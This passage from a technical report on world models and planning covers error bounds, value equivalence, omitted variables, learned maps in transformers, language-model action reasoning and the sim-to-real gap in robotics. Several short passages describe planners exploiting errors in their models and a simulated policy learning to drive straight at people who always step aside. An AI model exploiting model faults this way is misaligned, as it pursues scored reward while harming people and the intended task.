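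A short prediction also can't show what happens after it ends. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) says this matters for safety because what happens beyond the prediction still affects any decision with later consequences. For example, a robot that accurately predicts 15 steps needs something besides that prediction to avoid overloading a shelf that would collapse at step 40.

### Why planning makes errors worse

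So far the policy was fixed, and the only question was how wrong the model's estimate of its value is. A planner uses the model to choose the policy, which adds a bias, because the policies that look best include those whose value the model overestimates.

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each worth 50 points, and picks the one its model rates highest. The model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will typically be about 62.5, which is 12.5 points more than the plan is worth. The average overestimate is about 8 points with 10 plans and about 19 with 10,000, so comparing more plans increases it.

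This does no harm while all the plans are equally good. But suppose there is also a familiar plan worth 55 points, which the model estimates exactly. The planner will almost never choose it, because one of the hundred poorly understood plans will nearly always appear to be worth more. The planner loses 5 points by preferring the plans that its model estimates least accurately.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this model exploitation. Policies trained in robot simulators can likewise exploit faults in the simulated physics. The loss is limited, though. If the model's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most b, the planner can underrate the best policy by b and overrate its own choice by b, so its choice is at most 2b worse than the best. Lobel and Parr point out that a tighter lemma therefore also tightens the limit on this loss. For d = 0.01, the loss is at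 most 1.7 points out of 10 at γ = 0.9, but 99.5 out of 100 at γ = 0.99, so even the best possible version of the lemma guarantees almost nothing for a long-range planner.

Dietterich gives another reason to distrust optimal plans. The optimum often lies on the boundary of the feasible region, the set of plans that satisfy all the constraints, and he says the model is most likely to be wrong there. In linear programming, where the objective and the constraints are all linear, if an optimum exists, at least one lies on the boundary. Suppose a robot carrying a box is 59.5 centimetres wide, and its model shows a 60-centimetre gap between the sofa and the wall. The shortest route goes through the gap. If the gap is really 59 centimetres, the robot gets stuck, although the same 1-centimetre error would have made no difference on a wider route.

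At some optima, small errors do little harm. A heating program that aims for the most comfortable temperature has an optimum in the middle of its range, where comfort changes slowly. If discomfort grows with the square of the error, being half a degree out causes a quarter as much discomfort as being one degree out. The danger is greatest where a small error takes the agent across a threshold, such as the width of a gap or the load at which a shelf breaks.

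A policy does not always exploit errors in its model. Janner and colleagues compared a trained hopper policy's returns in the model and in the real environment and found them highly correlated. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real returns. They suggest that short predictions give the policy less opportunity to exploit errors. Robust planning methods are meant to give similar protection by allowing for model error when choosing a plan.

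### When an omission does no harm

A model can leave out a great deal without any loss. Exact state abstraction merges states whose differences do not affect future reward. A designer can merge states if, for every action, they give the same reward and have the same probability of leading to each merged group. An optimal policy for the smaller model is then also optimal for the full one.

If the box can be in 100 places and the walls can be any of ten colours, there are 1,000 states. Wall colour affects neither the reward nor where a push leaves the box, so the designer can merge states that differ only in wall colour, leaving 100. But if the owner minds mud on the rug, the designer can't merge states with a muddy box and states with a clean one, because the reward for pushing the box across the rug depends on whether it is muddy.

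Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow a model to be wrong in more ways than this. Planning programs often use a model only to compute averages of the form

T[v](s) = average of (reward + γ × v(next state))

where v gives each state a value and the average depends on the policy. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if they always give the same T[v]. They may predict different next states as long as these averages agree.

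How much a model's error matters depends on how states are valued. For example, suppose a push moves a box either 1.9 metres or 2.1 metres with equal probability, while the model always predicts 2.0 metres. The error is harmless if a state's value rises linearly with the distance the box has moved, because the model still gives the correct average value. But the error is serious if there is a staircase 2.05 metres away, because half of the pushes send the box down the stairs and the model predicts that none will.

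Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. With all policies and all functions, only a perfect model is equivalent. In a world with 100 states and four actions, the transition probabilities have 39,600 free values. By their formula, ten independent functions and one policy for each action leave at most 36,000 of those values free, and 100 independent functions with the same policies leave none.

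They also show that the usual way of fitting a model, which makes the recorded transitions as probable as possible, can miss an available value-equivalent model because it may use the model's limited capacity on details that don't affect the averages. In experiments on moving through four rooms and catching a falling object, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than those trained the usual way, especially when the models were small. *Towards Safe World Models* reports the opposite danger, in which a planner chooses the wrong action even though ordinary measures of prediction look acceptable.

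A designer who knows what the agent will have to value can safely use a very simple model. But this knowledge must be complete. If the reward function leaves out dirt on the rug, a model without mud is value equivalent for every policy, so the omission counts as harmless by this standard.

### An omission that no test inside the model can find

Suppose a robot's owner would give it 10 points for delivering a box and subtract 1 point for each step and 10 for a dirty rug. The direct route crosses the rug and takes four steps, while the route around it takes seven. The robot's model has no variable for mud, and its reward function has no penalty for a dirty rug.

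| Route | Value in the model | True value, clean box | True value, muddy box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the rug | 6 | 6 | −4 |
| Round the rug | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The robot should go across if the box is clean and round if it is muddy. It could try to check its choice by simulating 1,000 trips, varying the friction between 0.2 and 0.6, or searching through more plans. But these tests use only the model's variables, which have the same values whether the box is clean or muddy. Each test therefore gives the same answer in both cases and must be wrong in one of them.

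Checking the model against new data won't help if the data record only positions. The model may predict every position correctly, and the measured d will then be close to zero. MBPO trains several models and uses their disagreement to represent uncertainty in regions with little data. That won't help either, because models that all learned from the same records without mud may agree perfectly.

The simulation lemma doesn't cover this case either. It assumes that the model and the world have the same states, and that somebody knows how wrong the model's rewards are. Here the largest error is a missing penalty the designer never knew about.

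The evidence has to come from outside the model, such as from an owner who looks at the rug or an engineer who adds a sensor. A robot could get an indirect hint if mud also changed something it records. For example, if muddy boxes slid further than clean ones, identical pushes would produce two clusters of results, which would suggest a missing variable without identifying it. If mud changes only the colour of the rug, a robot that records just positions will never get this hint.

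### How precise must a capable agent's model be?

The simulation lemma starts from the error in a model and bounds the loss that error can cause. Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind work in the other direction in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that a broadly capable agent must have learned a model, and they work out how accurate that model must be.

Their agent receives goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. Its failure rate δ is a number between 0 and 1. It means that for every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If P is the true probability of some transition, one can recover from the agent's choices an estimate whose error is at most

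√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 when a robot pushes it. The robot's first action commits it to one of two outcomes for the next 50 pushes, either at most k successes or more than k. A competent robot picks the more likely outcome. An observer raises k until the robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k". The switch comes at about 35, so the observer estimates the probability as 35/50, or 0.7.

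The theorem assumes a finite world with fixed probabilities and at least two actions. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, never chooses at random, and can get from any state to any other. The last assumption excludes permanent breakdowns, where a small error does the most harm.

For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of 101 steps, the formula limits the model's error to 0.075 for an event with probability 0.5. For an event with probability 0.01, the limit is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the theorem allows the agent to treat the event as impossible. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.001 for that event would require goals of about 22,000 steps. The paper concludes that limited agents need to learn only the more common transitions, while longer goals or fewer failures require a more accurate model.

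At the other extreme, an agent that cares only about the next state needs no such model. The paper proves that such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Adapting to a changed environment seems to require more than adapting to new goals. An earlier proof by Richens and Tom Everitt shows that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned which variables cause which, and the transition probabilities alone don't always determine this.

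Real agents are rarely this reliable, so Richens and colleagues tested a small agent in a random world with 20 states and five actions. It failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the formula predicts.

They conclude that if nobody can learn an accurate model of an open world, no agent can be guaranteed to handle long and varied goals there, even one built without an explicit model. This follows from the theorem, but only for agents that must succeed at the kinds of goals it describes. A robot that moves boxes, for example, doesn't have to bet correctly on the outcomes of its next 50 pushes.

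In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes extends the theorem and shows that simpler goals, each offering a choice between two sequences, are enough. With these goals, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n. He also notes that his result for partially observed worlds might be false if there is a penalty for taking time, which matters because most robots have to act quickly.

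His extension to those worlds also requires that the goals refer to the real state of the world, including parts that the agent can't see. If they refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying state. For example, a robot whose goals concern only the position of the box can meet them all without a model of mud.

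## Does learning the model from data remove the problem?

Learning can fill in some of the conditions and consequences that a designer leaves out. If a robot photographs the rug after every delivery, then with enough deliveries a learning program could discover that boxes from beside the front door leave dirt behind, even if the designer never thought of it. A robot that records only the position of its box will never learn about the mud. Dietterich argued that learning can't fill in everything the designer leaves out, because a model of everything would need far too much data.

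### Complexity and sample size

In simple cases, his ratio of model complexity to training data follows from ordinary averaging. Suppose half of a room has bare boards with a friction coefficient of 0.3, and a rug with a coefficient of 0.5 covers the other half. A robot takes n measurements spread evenly over the floor, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.1. Its model divides the floor into k equal zones and gives each zone its own value, so each value is the average of n/k measurements. The random errors then contribute

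0.1² × k / n

to the average squared error, which is complexity divided by the amount of data. A zone that includes both boards and rug has a further error, because no single value is right for both. The table gives the typical error from both sources together (the square root of the average squared error).

| Model of the floor | 100 measurements | 10,000 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| One value for the whole room | 0.10 | 0.10 |
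| One value for the boards and one for the rug | 0.014 | 0.0014 |
| One value for each of 100 squares | 0.10 | 0.01 |

With 100 measurements, the crudest model and the most detailed one do equally badly. More data improves the detailed model but not the crude one, which settles at 0.4 and stays wrong everywhere. The two-value model is best throughout, but building it requires knowing where the rug is.

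Very large neural networks often predict new cases well even when they have more adjustable parameters than training examples, although models with so many parameters would be expected to fit mostly noise. This is partly because the number of parameters can be a poor measure of complexity. Suppose a program predicts the force needed to push a box as (a + b) × weight. It has two parameters, but one example, a 10-kilogram box that needs 29 newtons, is enough to fix a + b at 2.9. The program makes the same predictions however it divides the 2.9 between a and b.

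The redundancy in large networks is less obvious, but many settings of their parameters fit the same examples. Training tends to reach some of these settings rather than others, and this tendency is called an inductive bias. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) explains why every learner depends on one. By the "no free lunch" theorem, if any function could have produced the data, no learning algorithm predicts unseen cases better than another on average. A network that generalizes well does so because its bias happens to suit the problem.

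Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, measured the effects of data and size separately. They trained small networks to continue sine waves, after cutting the range of positions into V numbered bins. At the start, a network has no information that bin 12 lies next to bin 13, so it must learn the layout from examples. Over the range they tested, the error in the learned layout followed

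error ∝ V^1.33 / D^1.15

where D is the amount of training data. By this formula, going from 64 bins to 1,024 requires about 25 times as much data for the same accuracy. The network represents each bin by a list of numbers, and making these lists longer than about eight numbers had almost no effect, although it added parameters.

Dietterich's ratio holds up fairly well if complexity means the number of separate facts that must be learned from the data, but badly if it means the number of parameters. A home involves a very large number of such facts, and some rarely appear in the records.

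### Conditions that rarely occur

Suppose that 1,000 different things can spoil a robot's delivery, such as a wedged door or a sleeping dog, and that each occurs independently on one trip in 10,000. A designer could reasonably ignore any one of them, but together they affect 9.5 per cent of trips. After 1,000 trips, the robot will have encountered only about 95 of them, and about 9 per cent of its later trips will involve at least one that is new to it. After 10,000 trips, that share is still 3.6 per cent.

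Sharing data helps a great deal. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would soon make a million trips and would almost certainly meet every item on the list. But the list could contain a million problems, each occurring on one trip in ten million. These would again affect 9.5 per cent of trips, and the fleet's million trips would reveal less than a tenth of them. How much data can help therefore depends on how much of the total risk comes from very rare causes, which is hard to estimate from records that don't contain them.

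### Watching is not the same as acting

Even a large dataset can mislead if the recorded actions depended on something the records omit. Suppose a robot learns from 1,000 deliveries by a careful housekeeper. She took the box round the rug on the 200 occasions when it was muddy and pushed it across on the other 800, when it was clean. The records include the route and the state of the rug but not whether the box was muddy. They show 800 crossings and no dirty rugs, so a program that learns from them will predict that crossing is safe. If the robot crosses every time, it will dirty the rug on about 200 of its next 1,000 trips.

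Statisticians write the difference as

P(dirty | crossed) = 0, but P(dirty | do(cross)) = 0.2

where "do" means that the agent crosses whatever the state of the box. Another million deliveries by the same housekeeper would lead to the same false conclusion. A mud sensor would help, because the robot could then see that nobody had ever pushed a muddy box across the rug. But the records still wouldn't show what happens if somebody does. They would look exactly the same in a house where mud never came off and the housekeeper was being overcautious.

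A robot that experiments can avoid this trap because it chooses its own actions. It can push a muddy box across the rug to see what happens, and the only harm is a few dirty rugs. Experimenting with gas leaks would be too dangerous, so for actions like these the robot has to rely on somebody's assumptions about causes.

### When every candidate model is wrong

A learning program picks from a set of candidate models, and the true process may not be among them. Given enough data, the usual fitting methods then settle on the candidate closest to the truth. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(x) is the true probability of outcome x and q(x) is the candidate's, the divergence is

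Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

summed over all outcomes. It is zero only if the two agree completely. Since p(x) multiplies every term, a candidate can badly misjudge a rare outcome and still count as close. For example, a candidate that puts a 1-in-1,000 accident at 1 in 100,000 has a divergence of 0.0036 (with natural logarithms). One that puts an even chance at 45 per cent has a divergence of 0.0050. By this measure, underestimating the accident a hundredfold is the smaller mistake.

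Which candidate model fits best also depends on where the data came from. If nine-tenths of the friction measurements come from boards, fitting a model with a single value gives 0.32. In a room that is nine-tenths rug, the best single value is 0.48, so a robot may have learned the best available model of the room where the data was collected and still push too gently in this one.

Bayesian learning can do worse than settle on the closest candidate. A Bayesian learner gives each candidate a probability and revises it after every observation. Suppose it has two candidate models of a door and considers them equally likely. One is an easy door that opens on 80 per cent of pushes, and the other is a stiff door that opens on 20 per cent. The real door opens on 50 per cent of pushes. Before the first push, the learner's average prediction is also 50 per cent, which is correct.

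After that, each success multiplies the odds in favour of the easy door by 4, and each failure divides them by 4. In more than a third of runs of 100 pushes, the split between successes and failures will be 55 to 45 or more uneven. The odds are then at least 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, in favour of one of the two wrong models, so the learner is nearly certain of it and predicts worse than before.

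This happens because the truth lies between the two candidates, so only an average of them can match it. One repair is to give each observation less weight than Bayes' rule does. At a tenth of the usual weight, the million-to-one odds become 4 to 1, and the prediction is 68 or 32 per cent instead of 80 or 20. Adding a candidate that gives a 50 per cent chance of opening would work better, but the designer would have to think of including it.

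### A street map learned from taxi routes

When researchers train a network on data from a system they already know, they can compare the model it learns with the true one. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi journeys through Manhattan. The networks were not given the street map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each journey consisted of an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, and the networks learned to predict the next direction. Some trained on shortest routes and others on random walks through the streets.

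The networks passed the usual tests of whether they had learned the map. Nearly all their preferred turns were legal, and 97 per cent of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. But choosing legal moves is weak evidence that a network has learned the map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

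They therefore used a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both, so the network should treat them alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained on shortest paths scored 0.10 on this test, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the random-walk network's routes, it had streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed above other streets.

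Vafa and colleagues also forced the networks to take detours, by replacing some turns with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. When 1 per cent of turns were replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99 to 66 per cent. When 10 per cent were replaced, it fell to 6 per cent. For the random-walk network, 93 per cent of routes were still valid when half of all turns were replaced, and 51 per cent when three-quarters were. They concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the map.

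Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's internal activity and concluded instead that the network had a good map and was using it. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections, they could read the taxi's position from this activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also replaced the code for the taxi's position with the code for another intersection next to the destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network then chose the right turn for the new position in more than half of the trials.

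The illegal turns happened because the network sometimes misidentified its current intersection. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping codes in a small part of its internal space. When the signal for the current position is weak, the code for a wrong intersection can become the strongest. The signal was weakest at positions at least 60 moves into a journey and at least 20 moves from the destination. These made up 0.1 per cent of positions in ordinary journeys but 5.4 per cent in the test. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

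Their finding doesn't extend to the network trained on shortest paths, from which the same method could read the position with 90 per cent accuracy for only 12.7 per cent of intersections. That network was smaller and had much less data, but the figure was still only 17.1 per cent for a large network trained on slightly varied shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues regard the kind of data as the most important factor. Records of efficient driving contain few examples of what happens when a driver does something odd.

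Even the random-walk network had an easy task compared with a household robot. The streets never changed, each turn always had the same result, and the training data included 91 million walks. The detours used only legal streets. A taxi with a perfect copy of this map could still drive into a trench that workers dug that morning.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong law

A network can predict well without learning the mechanism behind its data. In their 2025 work, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on planetary positions from 10 million simulated sequences. It predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then gave it a small sample of the true gravitational forces and trained it further to predict the rest. A network that had learned Newton's law of gravitation should need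 few examples, because the law gives the force F directly from the two masses and the distance r between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The predicted forces were inaccurate. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted them, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A control program that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

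Liu and colleagues traced part of this failure to the experimenters' decision to divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network had learned only approximately how the bins were laid out, so it couldn't work out distances accurately enough to calculate forces. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training data so that the network would learn to tolerate its own errors.

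This new network predicted orbits well by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing the curve, much as Kepler had done before Newton. The researchers could recover the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces with only about 0.9. When they restricted the network's input to the last two positions, the forces became easier to recover than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999.

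Liu and colleagues chose two positions because Newtonian mechanics needs no more than that, so this choice came from physicists' knowledge and not from the data. The ellipse-fitting network made better long-range predictions than the force-based one, so accuracy didn't favour Newton's law. They suspect that the force-based network would do better in unfamiliar situations, but call this speculation. Neither network could predict the effect of a passing star's pull, because every training orbit was around a single central body.

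Training to predict the next move can also make a network drop details that it will need for another task. Vafa and colleagues tested this with Othello, a board game in which different positions can allow the same legal moves. When they trained networks further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but still gave the right set of legal moves. The missing details don't matter to a program that only has to make legal moves, but they do matter if someone later uses it to work out which player has more pieces.

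### Language models and the rules of action

Language models learn from text, which describes a far wider range of situations than taxi routes or orbits do. But to predict what an action will do, a model must also apply the relevant rules correctly. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) tested this on eight standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and moving objects with a gripper. Each question describes the rules and the starting state in English, lists up to 19 actions and asks about the result.

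GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, was better at predicting the effects of actions than their preconditions. When it had to write out its answers, it was correct on 82.5 per cent of questions about effects after a single action, but on only 27 per cent of questions about which actions were possible. After 19 actions, the figures were 76.6 and 41.7 per cent.

Handa and colleagues then rewrote some of the problems to include domain constraints, so that the model had to derive indirect effects. In one problem, a block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it, and "stable" if it is clear and on the table. Moving one block can make another stable, even though the rule for moving doesn't mention stability. Some of these chains of effects were four steps long.

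GPT-4o got none of the written answers right on these problems, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model designed for step-by-step reasoning, got 18.4 per cent right. Both did better on true-or-false questions, where guessing would get about half right. Depending on the number of actions, GPT-4o averaged 57 to 81 per cent on these and o1-preview averaged 71 to 86 per cent.

The written scores should be treated with some caution, because the reported error margins imply that o1-preview answered only about 38 questions and got seven right, and an answer could fail for leaving out one fact. Extra training can also raise low scores. On the problems without indirect effects, it raised a small Llama model's score on written answers from 22 to 61 per cent for one-action sequences, slightly above GPT-4o, though GPT-4o stayed ahead on longer ones.

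GPT-4o often left out the indirect effects, even though the question stated the rules for them. Handa and colleagues suggest that it had seen the original, public versions of these problems in training and was repeating the effects it had memorized from them. If so, learned knowledge can lead to wrong predictions when a particular house doesn't work like the usual one.

All these models are now two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but agents running on current models still caused some side effects in *RoboQuest*. Handa and colleagues' questions also supply every rule the model needs, so they test how well it derives the effects of known constraints, not whether it can think of one that nobody mentioned.

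### What text can and cannot supply

The best case for language models easing the problem is that they can suggest constraints nobody mentioned. McCarthy and the expert-system builders of the 1980s had no comparable tool. People have written about muddy boots, leaking boats, badge readers and many other everyday sources of trouble. The potato in the tail pipe is a stock example in writing about AI, so it appears many times in the training data of models that learn from that writing. A designer who overlooked mud could ask a language model what might go wrong when a robot pushes a box across a rug, and the answer would very likely include dirt.

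Broad training may also help with things that nobody has written about yet. Dietterich gives the example of a driverless car that encounters a Onewheel, a powered board that balances on a single wheel. A network trained on everything its developers could find might still have had no Onewheels in its training data, but he expects it to have the features to represent the board as different from any object in that data.

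Networks trained only to sort images into a fixed set of classes do less well. According to Dietterich, they detect when familiar features are missing but not when strange ones are present, so they still classify an elephant with wings as an elephant. A robot with this kind of door classifier could fail to detect the badge reader on a door at the hospital, because the door still has all the usual features of a door.

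Kvarnström and Doherty's first objection to a longer list of preconditions is that the designer's knowledge is incomplete. A language model greatly weakens this objection because it draws on what very many people know, but it doesn't remove it, because some conditions are new and others are too local for anyone to have written them down.

They also objected that a long list takes a lot of work to check, and a language model could make this worse. A designer might think of 20 things that can stop a car from starting, while a language model might list 2,000. The agent then has to judge which are likely enough to check. A trained network may do this quite well in familiar situations, because it responds to the whole scene at once instead of going through a list. But that judgement depends on how common each problem is, and text is a biased guide to this.

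The bias comes from the conventions of communication that McCarthy illustrated with the bird cage. Writers leave out what their readers will assume, and report what is unusual. For example, AI papers must mention potatoes in tail pipes far more often than drivers find them there, and hardly anyone has written that a tail pipe was clear. A robot that needs to know how often doors stick in a particular hospital will learn more from pushing a few hundred of them than from text.

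Text also doesn't describe the particular box in front of the robot. A language model can supply the general rule that mud comes off on rugs, but whether this box is muddy depends on where it stood ten minutes ago. The robot has to tip the box up and look to find out.

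## Where do robot simulators differ from the real world?

If a real robot needs a million ten-second attempts to learn to tip up a box, training takes about 116 days, and somebody has to put the box back after every attempt. Engineers therefore do much of the training in simulators, which can run thousands of copies of a robot at once. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, this has made it possible to train four-legged robots to walk in minutes. A simulator also supplies the exact position of every object, and a simulated robot can fall over without hurting anyone. But the physics is only approximate, as Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*.

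Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs developed on simulated robots would very probably fail on real ones, because real sensors and motors behave differently from simulated ones. In 1995, Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey used the phrase "reality gap" in the title of a paper on evolving robot controllers in simulation.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that people often confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one in dynamics, sensing, actuation or system design. Its two main parts are

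dynamics gap = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a), T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

perception gap = E[ D( O_sim(· | s), O_real(· | s) ) ]

T is the transition model, and O gives the probability of each sensor reading in a given state. D is any measure of how much two distributions differ, and E is an average over the states and actions that occur in the real environment.

The performance gap is the difference between how well one policy π does in simulation and in reality:

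performance gap = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

where J is the policy's expected sum of discounted rewards.

The reality gap can be large while the performance gap is small. If a simulator sets the floor's friction too low, a policy that pushes harder until the box moves will still deliver it both in simulation and in the room. A policy that always pushes with the same force may move the box only in simulation, and so have a large performance gap. A small reality gap can also lead to a large performance gap. If a simulator is wrong only about the width of the space beside the sofa, its average error is tiny, but a robot that has to go through that space may get stuck every time.

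A policy needs a high score in the real world as well as a small performance gap between simulation and reality. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the aim of transfer as making this gap as small as possible, but a robot that never moves would have no gap, because it scores zero in both. The gap also compares averages, so it can be zero for a policy that fails at different things in simulation and in reality.

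### What simulators leave out

Most robot simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid and joints as ideal. Real robot arms bend and vibrate under load, and their gears have some play. A policy trained on rigid objects may behave unpredictably when picking up a sponge.

Even when a simulator's equations are right, someone has to supply masses, friction coefficients and other parameters, some of which are hard to measure and change over time. A robot that relies on the wrong values will overshoot its target or stop short. AI agents now build some simulated scenes. *Physical AI*, a survey, describes a system in which GPT-6 Astra turned videos of a robot's workspace into simulated scenes and then wrote control programs in them. Of 18 tasks, ten succeeded in simulation, and eight of those ten also worked on the real arms. But when working from scans of rooms, Astra left 24 pairs of furniture pieces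 overlapping. The survey adds that parameters guessed from appearance are enough to keep a scene stable, but tasks that are sensitive to contact need calibrated ones.

Motors are another source of error. In most simulators, a motor delivers the requested torque instantly, but real motors lag behind their commands and may not respond to very small ones. The manufacturer's software may also filter the commands in undisclosed ways. A gripper moving at 1 metre per second travels 2 centimetres during a 20-millisecond delay, enough to miss a cup handle. Aljalbout and colleagues list jerky, late and unstable movements as the usual symptoms.

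The motor's maximum torque also depends on the battery. It falls in proportion to the voltage, which drops under load, in the cold and as the battery ages. Few simulators model this, so a policy that uses the robot's full torque in simulation may command more torque than the real robot can produce.

Simulated cameras often leave out lens flare and the distortion from recording an image line by line. Simulated depth sensors often return clean readings from shiny surfaces, where real ones return nothing. Many simulators add random noise to make up for this, usually with a fixed spread and no connection between one reading and the next. Averaging 100 readings with independent errors shrinks the typical error tenfold, but if a glossy table shifts all 100 by the same centimetre, the average is still a centimetre out. A policy that learned to rely on averaging will then act on the wrong distance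 as if it were accurate.

Simulated people usually follow set paths and react in a few simple ways. If they always step aside, a policy can learn to drive straight at them.

Wear and heat change a robot gradually. Parts loosen with use, and temperature affects motors, sensors and batteries. The robot's performance can drift, or it can develop vibrations it didn't have when new.

Some of these omissions are conditions that nobody listed, and others are consequences that nobody listed. Many are both.

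| Left out of the simulator | As an unlisted condition | As an unlisted consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | The robot can lift the box only if the voltage hasn't sagged | Each lift drains the battery |
| Heat | The motor gives its usual torque only within a certain temperature range | Each lift warms the gearbox, which thins the grease and changes the friction |
| Wear | The grip holds only if the rubber pads aren't smooth | Each grasp wears the pads down |
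| People | The path is safe only if nobody steps into it | The robot's approach makes somebody step back, perhaps into a shelf |

In the first three rows, the consequence of one action becomes a condition for a later one, as when the traveller's trip to the airport also brought his gun to the gate. Simulated training usually misses this because the program resets the robot after every attempt. If each attempt lasts 30 seconds and starts with a cool motor and a full battery, the policy gets no training with the warmer motor and lower battery of a robot in the fourth hour of a shift.

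### Why contact is hard to simulate

Pushing a box depends on contact, which is harder to simulate than free movement. *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2018) compared several physics programs with recordings of a real arm and concluded that simulating the arm's own movement was largely solved, but simulating what happens when objects touch was not.

Where two surfaces meet, their atoms repel each other and microscopic bumps catch, bend and lock together. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, explain that nobody can compute this directly at the scale of a robot. Contact models instead imitate its two main results, which are that solid objects don't pass through each other and that rubbing surfaces lose energy. For a box on a floor, with gap d and upward force f, the ideal rules are:

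- d ≥ 0, f ≥ 0 and d × f = 0. The box never sinks into the floor, the floor never pulls, and it pushes only when the two are touching.
- Friction is at most μ × f, where μ is the friction coefficient.
- If the box slides, friction is exactly μ × f and points directly against the motion.

The forces that the second rule allows form a round cone on a graph, because the limit is the same in every horizontal direction and grows with f. Some simulators use a pyramid instead, because its flat sides are easier to compute with. The simplest version limits friction separately along two perpendicular axes.

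For the 10-kilogram box with μ at 0.3, friction should never exceed 29 newtons. If the program allows 29 newtons along each axis, friction along the diagonal can reach 42. A push of 35 newtons then moves the box along an axis but not diagonally. The direction of the force is also wrong. If the box slides at 10 degrees to one axis, the program applies the full 29 newtons against the motion along each axis, so friction acts at 45 degrees to the axis instead of 10 and pushes the box off course. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes this as a bias toward the pyramid's corners, and *CLASH* (2026) notes the same mismatch between the directions of friction and motion.

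Other simulators, including the widely used MuJoCo, keep the round cone but relax the first rule. In the pure form of this method, the floor pushes on a sliding object across a gap equal to the time step × μ × the sliding speed. With a step of 4 milliseconds and a μ of 0.5, a box sliding at 1 metre per second floats 2 millimetres above the floor. Beker and colleagues call this lift-off. They also describe creep, in which an object that should stay still slowly slides.

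These errors are harmless in many tasks, and *Physical AI* observes that a soft contact model may describe a rubber fingertip better than a rigid one. But when a robot has to fit a part into a tight hole, soft contact can let the simulated part slip in where a real one would jam. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) implemented and compared the common methods and found that some can severely widen the gap between simulation and reality.

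Many simulators also let objects touch only at points. A person standing on one foot can resist being turned because friction acts across the whole sole. Friction at a single point has no leverage, so it can't resist twisting. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared simulated and real jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. When Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, the simulated robot twisted much more sharply than the real one. The researchers suspect that the real feet resisted the twist because they touched the ground over an area.

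The program must also find the contact points. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight methods, none of which gave correct contact information in every test. Sometimes the rules also allow more than one answer. For example, many ways of dividing a perfectly rigid table's weight among its four legs satisfy all the rules, and the solver picks one. A policy trained to read force sensors in the legs would learn from that arbitrary choice.

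### Why stiff contacts need small time steps

A simulator advances time in steps of length Δt. Beker and colleagues give the rule that most simulators use:

new velocity = old velocity + acceleration × Δt

new position = old position + new velocity × Δt

The simulator calculates the acceleration once per time step and applies it for the whole step. This causes errors if the force should have changed during the step, and contact forces change very quickly.

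Suppose the floor acts as a stiff spring that pushes back with 100 newtons for every millimetre the box sinks into it. The 10-kilogram box weighs 98 newtons, so its resting level is about 1 millimetre deep. Now suppose the box is released from rest 0.1 millimetres below that level, with no damping. The table gives its depth below the resting level in millimetres, with negative numbers when it is above.

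| Time step | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
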